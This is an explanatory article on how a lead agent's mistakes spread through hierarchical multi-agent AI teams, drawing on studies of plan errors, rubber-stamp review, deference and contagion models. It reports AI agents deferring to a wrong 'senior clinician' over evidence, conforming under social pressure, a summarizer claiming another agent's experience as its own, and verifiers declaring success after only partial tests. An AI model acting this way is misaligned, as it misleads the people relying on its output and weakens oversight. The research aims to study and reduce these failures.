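# Error propagation from a lead agent in hierarchical multi-agent systems

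## What a lead agent does and how its mistakes reach the whole team

In a hierarchical multi-agent system, one AI agent directs the others. The lead agent plans the work, assigns parts of it to worker agents and combines the results they report back. Developers also call the lead an orchestrator, manager or supervisor, and the workers subagents, helpers or teammates. Some systems also have a reviewer agent that approves, rejects or criticises plans or pieces of work. In a flat team, no agent has authority over another.

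Error propagation means that other agents adopt one agent's mistake, or that the mistake survives into the final result. A lead agent's mistakes can spread especially easily in both ways, because every worker starts from the lead's description of the task, and the workers' findings usually reach the user only through the lead.

### Agents and their context windows

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An agent is such a model plus software that lets it act. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) calls this software scaffolding and counts tools, communication protocols and memory among its parts. The model writes a command, for instance to search the web or run a test. The software executes the command and returns the output to the model, which then writes its next command. This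 repeats until the model gives a final answer.

Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only what is in its context window, the text it receives as input at each step: the instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the output of its tools. The window has a maximum size, so Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarizes the history of a long session to make it fit, according to Anthropic's guide to the context window. Two agents that run on the same model have separate windows, and neither has access to the other's work unless something passes it between them.

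### The steps of a run

One task on which Anthropic tried its research system in 2025 was to list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 stock index. A single agent failed at this with slow, one-after-another searches, according to Anthropic's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. A lead agent with workers found the correct answers. A run of this kind goes roughly as follows:

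1. The lead reads the request and settles what would count as an answer.
2. It splits the task, say into batches of companies.
3. It writes an instruction for each worker.
4. The workers search at the same time, each in its own context window.
5. Each worker sends back a short report.
6. The lead turns the reports into one answer, a step known as synthesis.

The lead may also send workers out for another round, or pass the draft to a reviewer first.

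Very little text travels between the lead and a worker. In Anthropic's developer documentation, a worker starts a fresh conversation, its tool calls and intermediate results stay there, and only its final message returns to the lead. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives a customer-service example in which a worker reads more than 2,000 tokens of order history and the lead, which answers the customer, receives 50 to 100. Some products loosen this arrangement. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes agent teams in which workers can message one another and pick tasks from a shared list, though one session remains the lead throughout.

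Early versions of this design appeared in 2023, when research systems such as ChatDev and MetaGPT gave language-model agents the roles of a software company's staff, such as product manager, programmer and tester. Products followed in 2025, among them Anthropic's research system and Claude Code, which delegated subtasks to workers. The research organisation Epoch AI observed in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) that builders still defined workers' roles by hand in long prompts, and predicted that models trained to coordinate would make this unnecessary. Claude Code gained agent teams in February 2026, as Osmani reported in *Claude Code Swarms* (2026). OpenAI made subagents generally available in its coding agent, Codex, the next month, as Willison reported in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*. By November the prediction looked sound. Martin (2026), in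 *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, described a team of one lead and 999 helpers that reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic gave the team no structure beyond those two roles.

### Why builders use the design, and what it costs

The simplest reason to split work among several agents is that they can run many searches at once and together cover more ground than one agent can within a single context window. Whether this also saves time depends on the task. Epoch AI cites a cut of up to 90% in research time on complex queries, but Anthropic warns that multi-agent systems often take longer overall because they do much more computation, and it names thoroughness as the main benefit.

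Builders also want to protect the lead's context. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide for users of Codex, warns that in a long session useful information gets buried under logs and exploration notes ("context pollution"), and the model performs worse as the session fills with less relevant details ("context rot"). Workers keep that clutter in their own context windows and, by design, send the lead only a short report, which also keeps evidence from the lead. Anthropic adds specialisation as a third reason, since an agent with twenty or more tools struggles to choose the right one.

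Anthropic's lead-and-workers system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test, according to figures Willison quotes. This is one company's test of a task that divides easily. Google researchers who compared five team designs found both gains and losses.

All of this uses a lot of tokens, and developers pay by the token. Anthropic says a multi-agent system usually costs 3 to 10 times as much as a single agent on an equivalent task. According to Anthropic's cost guide, Claude Code's agent teams use about 7 times as many tokens as a standard session when the workers plan before they act, and usage grows roughly in proportion to team size. The often-repeated factor of 15 compares a multi-agent system with an ordinary chat. A single agent already uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, so going from one agent to several multiplies usage by 3.75, the figure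 Epoch AI reports. OpenAI confirms that subagents use more tokens than a single agent but gives no multiple.

The 1,000-agent team used about 2 billion output tokens, a third of the 6 billion that an earlier version of the project had needed. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) gives the list price of Claude Fable 5.2 as $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, the output alone would cost around $80,000. Such costs give builders a reason to keep reports short and skip second opinions, both of which make a lead's mistakes harder to catch.

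### Four points where a lead's mistake enters or survives

The first is the plan. Suppose the lead in the board-members task works from last year's list of companies. Each worker finds the right directors for its batch, but the combined answer is still wrong. Comparing the workers' reports would not reveal the error, because no worker made a mistake. This is a shared error, a mistake that reaches all workers from one source, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right. Reid and colleagues note that when an orchestrator splits a task badly or picks the wrong specialist, the failure affects every agent downstream. A poor plan can also be merely wasteful. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still lists starting more subagents than the task needs as a behaviour developers may see.

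A sound plan can still go wrong when the lead writes instructions for the workers. The user may have said early in the conversation that only current directors count, and the lead may leave this out. In Claude Code's agent teams, a new worker loads the project's standing files and the lead's instruction, but Anthropic notes that it does not receive the lead's conversation history and advises putting task-specific details in the instruction. Martin reports that in the 1,000-agent run, Anthropic told the helpers to check with the lead if a task was unclear. That rule helps with vague instructions but does little to catch an instruction that is clear but wrong.

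Review is the next chance to stop the mistake, but only if it includes a check that could lead to rejection. Approval without such a check is rubber-stamping, and Claude Code does it by design. When a worker submits its plan, the software approves the plan in the lead's name as soon as the request arrives, "without the lead reviewing it", according to Anthropic's documentation. (The worker's later edits and commands still go through the ordinary permission checks.) Reviewing agents can also rubber-stamp work because of how they are instructed. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good will rubber-stamp it. Anthropic describes verifiers that declare success after one or two tests pass, and recommends ordering them to run the complete test suite.

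Running the whole test suite is an external check whose result does not depend on any agent's opinion, but it checks only what its tests were written to check. In the pattern Anthropic recommends, the main agent gives the verifier the finished work and the criteria for success. If those criteria rest on a misreading of the user's request, work that follows the misreading will pass.

Finally, the lead can lose correct findings when it combines the workers' reports. In Anthropic's example of a code review, the security worker finds a flaw in the login system that also matters to the architecture worker. The lead has to recognise the connection and pass the finding on, and after several such handoffs critical details are often "lost or summarized away". The lost detail may be a qualification of a few words. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, one agent reports that an electrical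 substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. A second agent thinks this means repaired and tells the public to resume normal use, and the surge in demand causes another blackout. Those two agents are peers, but a lead that condenses a dozen reports could make the same mistake with any of them.

### What a worker needs in order to object

Workers could in principle correct many of these mistakes by dissenting, which means raising an objection, a contrary finding or a limitation that goes against the plan or the prevailing answer. To object to a bad plan, though, a worker needs a fact that conflicts with it, and Reid and colleagues observe that workers under an orchestrator generally cannot see the full task. For example, a worker with ten companies on its list might discover that one of them has left the index, but it has no way to discover that an eleventh is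 missing from its list.

The obvious remedy is to give each worker the lead's whole history. Some Codex users found that their subagents were already getting it. *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a post on OpenAI's forum, compares two machines in the same household. The first ran 360 subagents from a long-running session, and the second ran 352 from a new one. Usage on the first was 2.6 times as high. This is one user's audit, not a controlled test, but it gives an idea of how much copying the history can add to usage. Another drawback is that although the worker receives the user's original words, which may expose the lead's misreading, it also receives all the reasoning that led to it.

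A worker that has the facts may still show deference to the lead, which means following another agent's judgment because of its role or standing, beyond what its evidence warrants. Or the worker may miss the problem for the same reason the lead did. Most teams run on copies of one model or on close relatives, and Reid and colleagues argue that such agents have correlated blind spots. They imagine five fraud detectors, all variants of one base model, that unanimously clear a fraudulent scheme because the base model misreads a particular phrase. The argument is plausible, but the example is hypothetical and includes no measured rate of such failures.

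### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much these differences matter. Three workers answer the same yes-or-no question, each is independently wrong 10% of the time, and the team adopts the majority answer. The majority is wrong when exactly two workers err (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027) or all three do (0.1³ = 0.001), so the team is wrong 2.8% of the time.

If the lead misframes the question in 10% of runs and all three workers follow it to the same wrong answer, the team is wrong in those runs and in 2.8% of the other 90%.

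| Assumption | Team is wrong |
| :- | :- |
| The lead always frames the question correctly | 2.8% |
| The lead misframes it 10% of the time and all workers follow | 12.5% |
| As above, but each worker independently objects to a bad framing with probability 0.3, and one objection is enough to fix it | 6.1% |
| As above, but the workers share their blind spots and object together or not at all | 9.6% |

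In the second row, the lead accounts for about four-fifths of all wrong answers, so extra workers barely help. Going from three workers to five cuts the majority's own error rate from 2.8% to 0.9%, but the team is still wrong 10.8% of the time. Unanimous answers also become less reliable than split ones. They are wrong 13% of the time, compared with 10% for two-to-one splits, because a bad framing always produces unanimity. Without misframing, a unanimous answer would be wrong about once in 730 cases.

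Objections help a great deal when they are independent. Each of the three workers has a 70% chance of staying silent about a bad framing, so the chance that all three stay silent is 0.7³, or 34%, and the team fixes about two-thirds of bad framings. If the workers share the same blind spots, three of them catch no more than one would, and the team fixes only 30%.

The example favors the hierarchy in two ways. It leaves out mistaken objections to sound framings, which would take time and could make the lead abandon a correct plan. It also assumes that the lead acts on every valid objection. If the lead dismissed half of them at random, the error rate in the third row would rise from 6.1% to 8.8%, even though the workers noticed and reported as much as before.

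## A clinical pipeline in which agents follow a wrong expert

An agent with access to the correct answer may still adopt a wrong one because of who recommends it. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a chain of five agents to choose a treatment for a patient, and gave the third agent the role of a senior clinician with poor judgment. The chain chose the right treatment in all ten runs when the last two agents had no information about the clinician's standing, but the wrong one in all ten when they were told that the clinician was highly experienced.

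### The experiment

Each agent spoke once, in a fixed order:

1. A data agent added risk scores to the patient's record.
2. A guideline agent applied current clinical guidelines and recommended Plan A, which the researchers counted as correct.
3. The senior clinician recommended Plan B, which looked safe but was wrong. Its prompt told it to prefer common diagnoses and to discount "paper data".
4. An auditor checked for fatal allergies, absolute contraindications (conditions that rule a drug out) and dosing errors.
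5. A summarizer issued the final treatment plan.

The two conditions differed only in how the auditor's and summarizer's prompts described the clinician. In one, the prompts did not present the clinician as an authority, while in the other they stressed the clinician's experience and also warned that authorities can be wrong. No prompt told an agent to follow authority. Within each condition, all ten runs had the same outcome.

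| Condition | Guideline agent | Senior clinician | Auditor | Summarizer | Wrong final plans |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| No mention of authority | A | B | A | A | 0 of 10 |
| Experience stressed | A | B | B | B | 10 of 10 |

The published transcripts concern a 58-year-old man with severe pneumonia. Guidelines call for a combination of antibiotics, but the clinician wanted ciprofloxacin alone. Without the cue, the summarizer objected that 15% of local bacteria resist this class of drug and that a single drug would leave some likely pathogens uncovered. With the cue, it mentioned the guidelines but prescribed ciprofloxacin alone and rated its confidence "very high". In that run, it also seems to have adopted the clinician's voice, citing the clinician's experience as its own with the phrases "my clinical gestalt" and "my experience in similar contexts".

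Chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference, because a difference this large would appear in about one in 90,000 such experiments if the cue had no effect. Huang and colleagues call the failure deterministic, but ten runs cannot establish that. If the true error rate were 74%, all ten would still fail about one time in twenty. It is also unclear how far the result generalizes, because their account of the experiment does not name the model (elsewhere in the paper they used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and the transcripts cover a single patient.

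Because the wrong answers are uniform, they could mislead developers, who sometimes treat consistency as a sign of quality. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) mentions a clinical decision-support framework that was judged reliable because its outputs varied little over five runs. By that standard, the pipeline would count as equally reliable with and without the cue.

### When deference counts as excessive

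Huang and colleagues define excessive deference formally. Each agent's report contains a recommended action, the evidence for it and a label that marks the agent as an authority or not. Let P(a | e) be the probability, judged on everyone's evidence alone, that action a is the right one. Let ω(a) be the extra weight an action receives because an authority recommends it. Deference is excessive if

- the action with the highest ω(a) × P(a | e) differs from the action with the highest P(a | e),
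- the decision-maker chooses an action that an authority recommended, and
- that action has a worse outcome than the one the evidence favors.

Suppose the evidence gives Plan A an 80% chance of being right and Plan B 20%. If the clinician's title triples the weight of Plan B, Plan B scores 0.6 and Plan A still wins. If the title multiplies the weight by five, Plan B scores 1.0 and wins. The decision flips at a factor of four, so a sentence that raises the factor from three to five could change the decision in every run. A further increase to fifty would have no effect on the decision.

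The definition does not count harmless deference, such as an agent blindly following an expert to the right answer. It also treats the label as uninformative, although a good clinician's experience is some reason to listen. Huang and colleagues did not estimate either quantity in the formula. They took the guideline plan as the truth and counted the runs that ended in Plan B. This showed that the label changed the decision, but did not measure how much weight the clinician's experience deserved.

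Deference also has benefits, which a team would lose by removing every title. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, gave models 308 exam-style cases, each with a clinician's answer, and varied the clinician's rank. A correct answer raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points when it came from a specialist but lowered it by 3.2 points when it came from a medical student.

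Developers rarely know the probabilities in the formula, but they can check what a synthesis cites. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a team in which pediatrics, genetics and neonatology agents all diagnosed galactosemia, an inability to process a sugar found in milk. All three relied on the same false premise, that baby foods introduce lactose. The agent that combined their reports noted that "all three specialists" agreed and did not check the premise. In another team, three specialists also agreed, but each pointed to the same dark regions in a bowel scan, and the combining agent did not rely on their roles. The auditors counted only the galactosemia case as a failure, because the combining agent in that case accepted the claim based on who made it instead of checking it.

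### What a single pass can and cannot show

The two conditions differed only in the cue, so the experiment gives good evidence that the cue caused the change. It gives much less evidence about which agent failed and why. The summarizer read the clinician's recommendation and then an audit that endorsed it, so it may have deferred to the clinician, the auditor or both. Distinguishing these possibilities would require a run in which only one of the two agents received the cue.

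The auditor was also poorly placed to stop the error, because its instructions limited it to checking allergies, contraindications and doses. A plan can pass all of these checks and still be the wrong treatment. The auditor nevertheless sided with Plan A in every run without the cue, so the cue removed a largely accidental safeguard.

The guideline agent gave its recommendation before the clinician spoke and had no chance to reply. A second round might have saved Plan A, or the guideline agent might have given way as well.

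Another uncertainty is that the wrong recommendation always came after the right one. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) tested five models and found that each deferred more to an authority's wrong claim when it came at the end of the prompt than at the beginning, by up to 9.9 percentage points. Order alone cannot explain the result, because the clinician also spoke third in the runs without errors, but it may have made the cue more effective.

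Finally, the clinician was an expert, not a lead agent. It assigned no work and, unlike some managers, could not order a revision. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of authority in twelve-turn discussions among agents running on GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. Agents with expert roles, or roles that others admire, had more influence than agents with a formal right to decide, so a lead whose authority comes only from its position might receive less deference than the clinician did. The paper also found that the authorities gained influence because they held to their views while the other agents gave way. A lead that never reconsiders its plan could gain influence in the same way.

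### Whether more authority brings more deference

Huang and colleagues compared a cue with no cue, but did not vary how impressive the clinician sounded. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) varied the strength of authority and found no trend. The experiment used 100 scenarios in which 20 agents discuss a policy, such as a return to the office five days a week. Prompts gave 16 of the agents a private objection to the policy, told them that others seemed to support it, and told them to try to fit in. The policy's backing had five levels, from casual mentions by a few people to a mandate from a chief executive or government.

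An objector counted as conforming if its public statements were supportive or neutral. Averaged over eight models, conformity was 88% at the weakest level of authority, 80% at the next, and between those figures at the other three. It varied much more by model, from an average of 64% for GPT-4o mini to 94% for Kimi-K2.7. The instruction to fit in was only part of the explanation, since conformity still ranged from 52% to 92% without it and without the information about others' support.

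Several problems weaken the null result. A test on all 800 runs finds a difference between the authority levels (p = 0.005), although six of the eight models show none on their own, and conformity was highest at the weakest level of authority. Each level also had its own 20 scenarios, so the topic changed along with the authority. A keyword search determined whether a model had conformed. Most importantly, every policy had some backing, so the study had no condition without authority.

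The two results can both hold because of that missing condition. Huang and colleagues compared no authority with some authority, while YS compared some authority with more. If the first mention of authority pushes a decision past its threshold, as the factor of five does in the numerical example, stronger authority doesn't change the decision any further.

Other experiments make this explanation doubtful for factual questions. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the clinician's rank made a clear difference. The table shows how often each model switched to the clinician's answer when the two disagreed.

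| Model | Medical student | Resident | Attending physician | Specialist |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 5.4% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 3.2% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 3.1% | 4.4% | 6.3% | 5.8% |

*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) found a steeper gradient in three small models. A wrong hint from a board-certified physician cut accuracy on medical questions from about 60% without a hint to between 15% and 34%. The same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect. By contrast, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that models agreed with users' wrong opinions regardless of the expertise the users claimed. Joswin and colleagues point out that this earlier work put the claim before the question and theirs put it after, which may account for some of the disagreement.

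So far, rank seems to matter when a particular person vouches for a factual answer, but it may not matter when it is attached to a policy on which reasonable people differ. Both cases are relevant to a lead agent, because its plan resembles a policy and its claims about the task resemble a clinician's diagnosis.

Even a specialist persuaded the models in fewer than 15% of disagreements, compared with ten out of ten in the pipeline. One likely reason is that the clinicians in this comparison gave only an answer, while the clinician in the pipeline also gave reasons. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, a medical student who gave a valid explanation corrected 58.0% of GPT-4o's errors, compared with 36.4% for a specialist who gave none and 89.8% for a specialist who gave one. Invented explanations also worked, and led the models to abandon about 30% of their correct answers. But reasons alone cannot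 explain the difference, since the clinician in the pipeline argued for Plan B in both conditions and persuaded no agents without the cue.

### Whether an agent that yields has changed its view

If agents that defer have been persuaded, a developer who wants them to object again has to change their minds. But if they still have what they need to answer correctly, asking them differently might be enough. Neither experiment can show which is true, because the auditor and the summarizer gave no opinion before they read the clinician's, and in the study by YS the private objection was written into the prompt.

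Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, examined the models' internal activity. They used questions that require an unstated intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer "Madrid", a model has to identify Spain, an intermediate fact that Ni and Zou call the bridge. The agent first answers alone. Three scripted peers then all give the same wrong answer, for example "Rome", and a moderator asks the agent to answer again. Nobody has mentioned Spain or Italy, so if the agent now says "Rome" while "Spain" is still active inside the model, it is still computing the premise of the answer it gave up.

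Ni and Zou looked for the bridge with the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers, h, at every position in the text. The lens estimates which words the numbers at an intermediate layer ℓ are leading towards. It multiplies h<sub>ℓ</sub> by the matrix J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂h<sub>L</sub>/∂h<sub>ℓ</sub>], the average effect of small changes at layer ℓ on the last layer L, and converts the result into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The older logit lens omits the multiplication by J<sub>ℓ</sub>.

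Ni and Zou measured how often the bridge appeared among the 100 highest-scoring tokens, out of at least 128,000, and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated control bridge. A value of 0 means the original bridge was no easier to find than the control. They fixed the layers and hypotheses for each model before collecting its test data. They later repeated the test with the agent's own first answer hidden from it.

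| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Bridge reading | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge reading |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The readings are for agents that gave in. In three models, the readings were well above zero even with the first answer visible, but Llama showed almost nothing until its first answer was out of view. The logit lens found little in the same layers (at most 0.06 with the first answer visible), so a researcher who relied on it could have concluded that the premise was gone.

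Hiding an agent's own first answer from it also had a large effect on behavior, with Qwen3.5-4B giving in on 89% of questions instead of 8%. In another variant, the agent gave no answer before hearing from its peers, like the auditor and the summarizer in the clinical pipeline. The four models then gave in on 43% to 77% of questions, and three of them gave in more often than when they could see their own earlier answer. A single-pass pipeline may therefore make its later agents easier to sway because they have not yet given an answer of their own.

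A premise that can be read from a model's internals does not always influence its answer. When Ni and Zou strengthened the signal for the original bridge inside agents that had given in, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated bridge. The intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama. In the first round of free debates among three copies of a model, the most common stated answer was at least as accurate as the most common answer read from the internals, for all four models.

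### From a majority to a superior

Ni and Zou are careful about what they claim. A model that represents a premise need not believe it, and it may simply compute the premise afresh from the question. The peers were scripted and repeated one sentence word for word. The test also works only for facts the model knows, which were 3% to 9% of the collection. For hierarchies the most important limit is that the pressure came from a majority of equals. (Pressure can also run upwards, as when a majority of reviewers sways a senior agent.)

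*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) gives some reason to think that the findings carry over to a superior. In Llama-3.1-8B, the internal patterns that predict which of two conflicting instructions the model will obey were similar for conflicts between a chief executive and an intern, an expert source and a blog, and a majority and a minority. They were different for conflicts between the user and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The evidence comes from one small model, and the instructions concerned matters such as answer length, not facts.

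In one of Ni and Zou's controls, however, a coordinator ordered every agent to state the wrong answer regardless of what it believed, and nearly all complied. The bridge reading was 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other three models. An agent told what to say does not need to work out the answer itself, so Ni and Zou treat a low reading as uninformative. The same caution applies to any worker that follows a lead's direct order.

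Joswin and colleagues studied pressure from an authority and concluded that it erases the correct answer. They trained simple classifiers to identify the correct option from a model's internal activations. In Gemma-2-9B, the classifiers were right more than 90% of the time before the layer where the physician's hint took effect. After that layer, on questions where the hint had changed the model's answer, they were right about 5% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing. This result may reflect the final choice of a letter more than the knowledge behind it. Ni and Zou also tried to read answer letters at first, but when a coordinator dictated the letter, their method failed to rank the agent's own choice first in any of 1,000 cases, so they turned to premises.

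An example from Joswin and colleagues supports this interpretation. They asked Gemma-2-9B to reason step by step about a diabetic patient who had gone three days without insulin. Without a hint, the model correctly reasoned that the patient's urine would be acidic and low in bicarbonate, and chose the matching option. When a physician suggested option C, which lists raised bicarbonate, the model wrote the same correct reasoning but chose C. A lead agent would need to receive the full response, not just the letter, to see the contradiction.

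## How one false claim spreads from the centre of a team

A lead agent's mistake spreads partly because so many agents read it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a mathematical model similar to those for epidemics. The model leaves out rank and reputation, which swayed the agents in the clinical pipeline, and treats every agent as equally persuasive. Only the pattern of who reads whom differs, but a false claim still spreads faster from the centre. In a five-agent team with the paper's fitted values, a claim that starts with the lead spreads to an average of 74% of the team after one round of messages, compared with 33% for a claim that starts with a worker.

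### The model step by step

The model follows one false claim that is small enough to check on its own, for example, that a project depends on a certain software package. An agent has adopted the claim if its output asserts it or draws a conclusion that would fail without it. An agent that mentions the claim only to reject it has not adopted it. Automated scoring can miss this distinction. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a test in which the judge counted agents' reports of a teammate's error as the agents' own errors.

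A directed graph records who reads whom. It has an arrow from agent j to agent i if j's output enters i's context window. In a hierarchy with two-way messages, arrows run from the lead to every worker and back, and none run between workers. The adjacency matrix A contains the same information, with a 1 for every arrow and a 0 everywhere else. The model needs three more quantities:

- s<sub>i</sub>(t) is the probability that agent i holds the claim at round t.
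- β is the probability that one agent's message containing the claim makes one reader adopt it in the next round.
- δ is the probability that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, because it forgets the claim, corrects itself or runs an external check.

A message from agent j spreads the claim only if j holds it and the message works, which has probability βs<sub>j</sub>. The reader escapes only if every message it reads fails. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

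f<sub>i</sub>(t) = 1 − ∏(1 − βs<sub>j</sub>(t)),

where the product runs over all the agents that i reads. The next round's probability is

s<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = (1 − δ)s<sub>i</sub>(t) + (1 − s<sub>i</sub>(t))f<sub>i</sub>(t).

The left-hand term covers an agent that already held the claim and keeps it, and the right-hand term covers an agent that newly adopts it. Coverage, S(t), is the average of s<sub>i</sub>(t) over the team. Xie and colleagues call it a false consensus when coverage stays above a chosen threshold for several rounds.

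### A lead and four workers

For a lead that exchanges messages with four workers, the paper's fitted values are β = 0.67 and δ = 0. Suppose only the lead starts with the false claim. After one round, each worker has adopted it with probability 0.67, so coverage is (1 + 4 × 0.67) / 5, or 74%. In the next round, each worker that hasn't adopted the claim does so with probability 0.67. Each worker's overall probability of having adopted it rises to 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.67 = 0.891, and coverage rises to 91%.

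If a worker starts with the claim, only the lead reads it. The lead adopts it in the first round with probability 0.67, so coverage is (1 + 0.67) / 5, or 33%. In the second round, the lead's probability rises to 0.891, and each of the other three workers adopts the claim with probability 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.449, which brings coverage to 65%.

| Claim starts with | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
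| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The lead | 74% | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| A worker | 33% | 65% | 86% | 95% |

The 65% is an average over two kinds of run. If the lead adopts the worker's claim in the first round, coverage after the second averages 80%. If it does not, the other workers have not yet seen the claim, and coverage averages 33%. A lead that checks a worker's claim before passing it on protects the whole team, but no agent checks the lead's own claims before they reach the workers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly says that an error can stay local if the orchestrator compares workers against independent evidence, but becomes global if the orchestrator broadcasts a corrupted premise to all of them.

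The model probably overestimates how easily a lead adopts a worker's false claim, because true messages have no effect in it. A lead that reads one false report and three that contradict it adopts the false claim with probability 0.67, the same as if it had read only the false report.

A lead agent can spread a false claim further than other agents because more agents read its output. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) gave a false claim to one of six copies of Grok 4.3 and varied how many of the others read it. On average, a third of the readers adopted the claim whether there were two, four or five of them, so the average number of adopters rose from 0.67 to 1.33 and 1.67. This was a controlled demonstration and does not estimate how readily the model accepts false claims, because the agents saw reliability scores for both their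 own information and the incoming report. In all 420 decisions, they chose the information with the higher score or, if the scores were equal, answered that they were unsure.

### When a rare claim starts to grow

Xie and colleagues also derive a condition for early growth. While few agents hold the claim, 1 − s<sub>i</sub> is close to 1 and f<sub>i</sub> is close to β times the sum of the s<sub>j</sub> that agent i reads. If **s** is the list of all agents' probabilities and I is the identity matrix, the update becomes

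**s**(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA)**s**(t).

Multiplying by the same matrix round after round makes the list grow or shrink by a factor that settles near 1 − δ + βρ(A). The claim grows if this factor exceeds 1, which means

βρ(A) > δ.

Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It is the long-run factor by which the number of possible message routes grows with each extra step. With one lead and four workers, a message can go from the lead to any of the four workers, back to the lead, and out to any of the four again. The number of routes quadruples every two steps, so it doubles per step on average and ρ = 2. In a flat team of five in which every agent reads every other, ρ = 4.

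A lead with n workers has ρ = √n. If the 999 helpers in Anthropic's proof project had communicated only with the lead, ρ would have been about 32, and a claim would grow if β exceeded about a thirtieth of δ. In the five-agent example, βρ is 0.67 × 2 = 1.34 and δ is 0, so the condition correctly predicts growth.

If messages only flow down, from the lead to the workers, every route ends after one step, so ρ = 0 and the condition predicts no growth, however large β is. Yet the lead's error still reaches each worker with probability β. With δ = 0, coverage in every round is the same as with two-way messages (74%, 91% and so on), because each worker reads only the lead and the lead already holds the claim. The condition shows whether a claim can sustain itself by travelling in loops, but a lead can mislead its whole team without a loop.

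Niu and colleagues derive a similar threshold and point out that it does not determine which agents a claim can reach or how far it finally spreads. Crossing the threshold also does not guarantee an outbreak. In one of their simulated settings, with 32 agents and a growth factor 20% above the threshold, the claim spread to seven or more agents in only 19.6% of runs.

### What the fitted values measure

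The values β = 0.67 and δ = 0 describe how a meaningless codeword spread, not how readily agents believe a falsehood. Xie and colleagues gave one agent a random codeword and counted an agent as an adopter if its output contained the exact codeword. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each arrangement of five agents. In the table, ρ follows from each team's layout.

| Arrangement | β | δ | ρ | Final coverage |
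| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Lead and four workers, two-way messages | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | not reported | 82% |
| Flat team in which all read all | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

The one-way chain confirms the limit of the growth condition, since the codeword reached 92% coverage with ρ = 0.

The fitted curves follow the measured averages closely, but this is a weak test of the model because each curve has two adjustable values and only four data points. The fit also gives every agent the same starting probability, so it can't show whether a claim spreads further from the lead than from a worker. β is meant to describe the agents and not the layout, yet it ranges from 0.37 to 0.92 across layouts. The values of δ are tiny, as expected, because no agent has a reason to correct a meaningless string.

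Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, come closer to measuring belief. They gave an agent its own evidence, such as retrieved passages or a database's structure, and compared its answers with and without a message from another agent. Across five models and five benchmarks, agents that saw the message changed 297 of their 2,667 correct answers to wrong ones, or 11.1%. The highest rate for any one model on a single benchmark was 32%. In 77 of 82 audited cases, the agent switched to the wrong answer given in the message.

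Putting these rates into the five-agent example, still with δ = 0, gives a much slower spread:

| β | Lead starts: rounds 1 and 2 | Worker starts: rounds 1 and 2 |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 0.67 | 74%, 91% | 33%, 65% |
| 0.32 | 46%, 63% | 26%, 37% |
| 0.11 | 29%, 37% | 22%, 25% |

The agent that starts with the claim already makes up 20% of the team, so the bottom row shows that a worker's error hardly spreads. The true rates for false messages are probably higher than 11% and 32%, because some of the messages in these experiments were correct. Workers without evidence of their own are also easier to mislead. When the sender was wrong, the receiver most often both copied the error and was unable to answer correctly alone.

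Gong and colleagues found that agents gave up correct answers about equally often whether the message came from a teammate, from an "unverified tool output" or from no named source. This supports the model's assumption that content can spread an error without any deference to the sender. It is also consistent with the clinical experiment, in which the cue was a senior expert's experience and not just team membership.

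Making agents ignore messages would lower β, but the agents would also miss correct information. When the sender was right, removing its message reduced the receiver's accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 percentage points.

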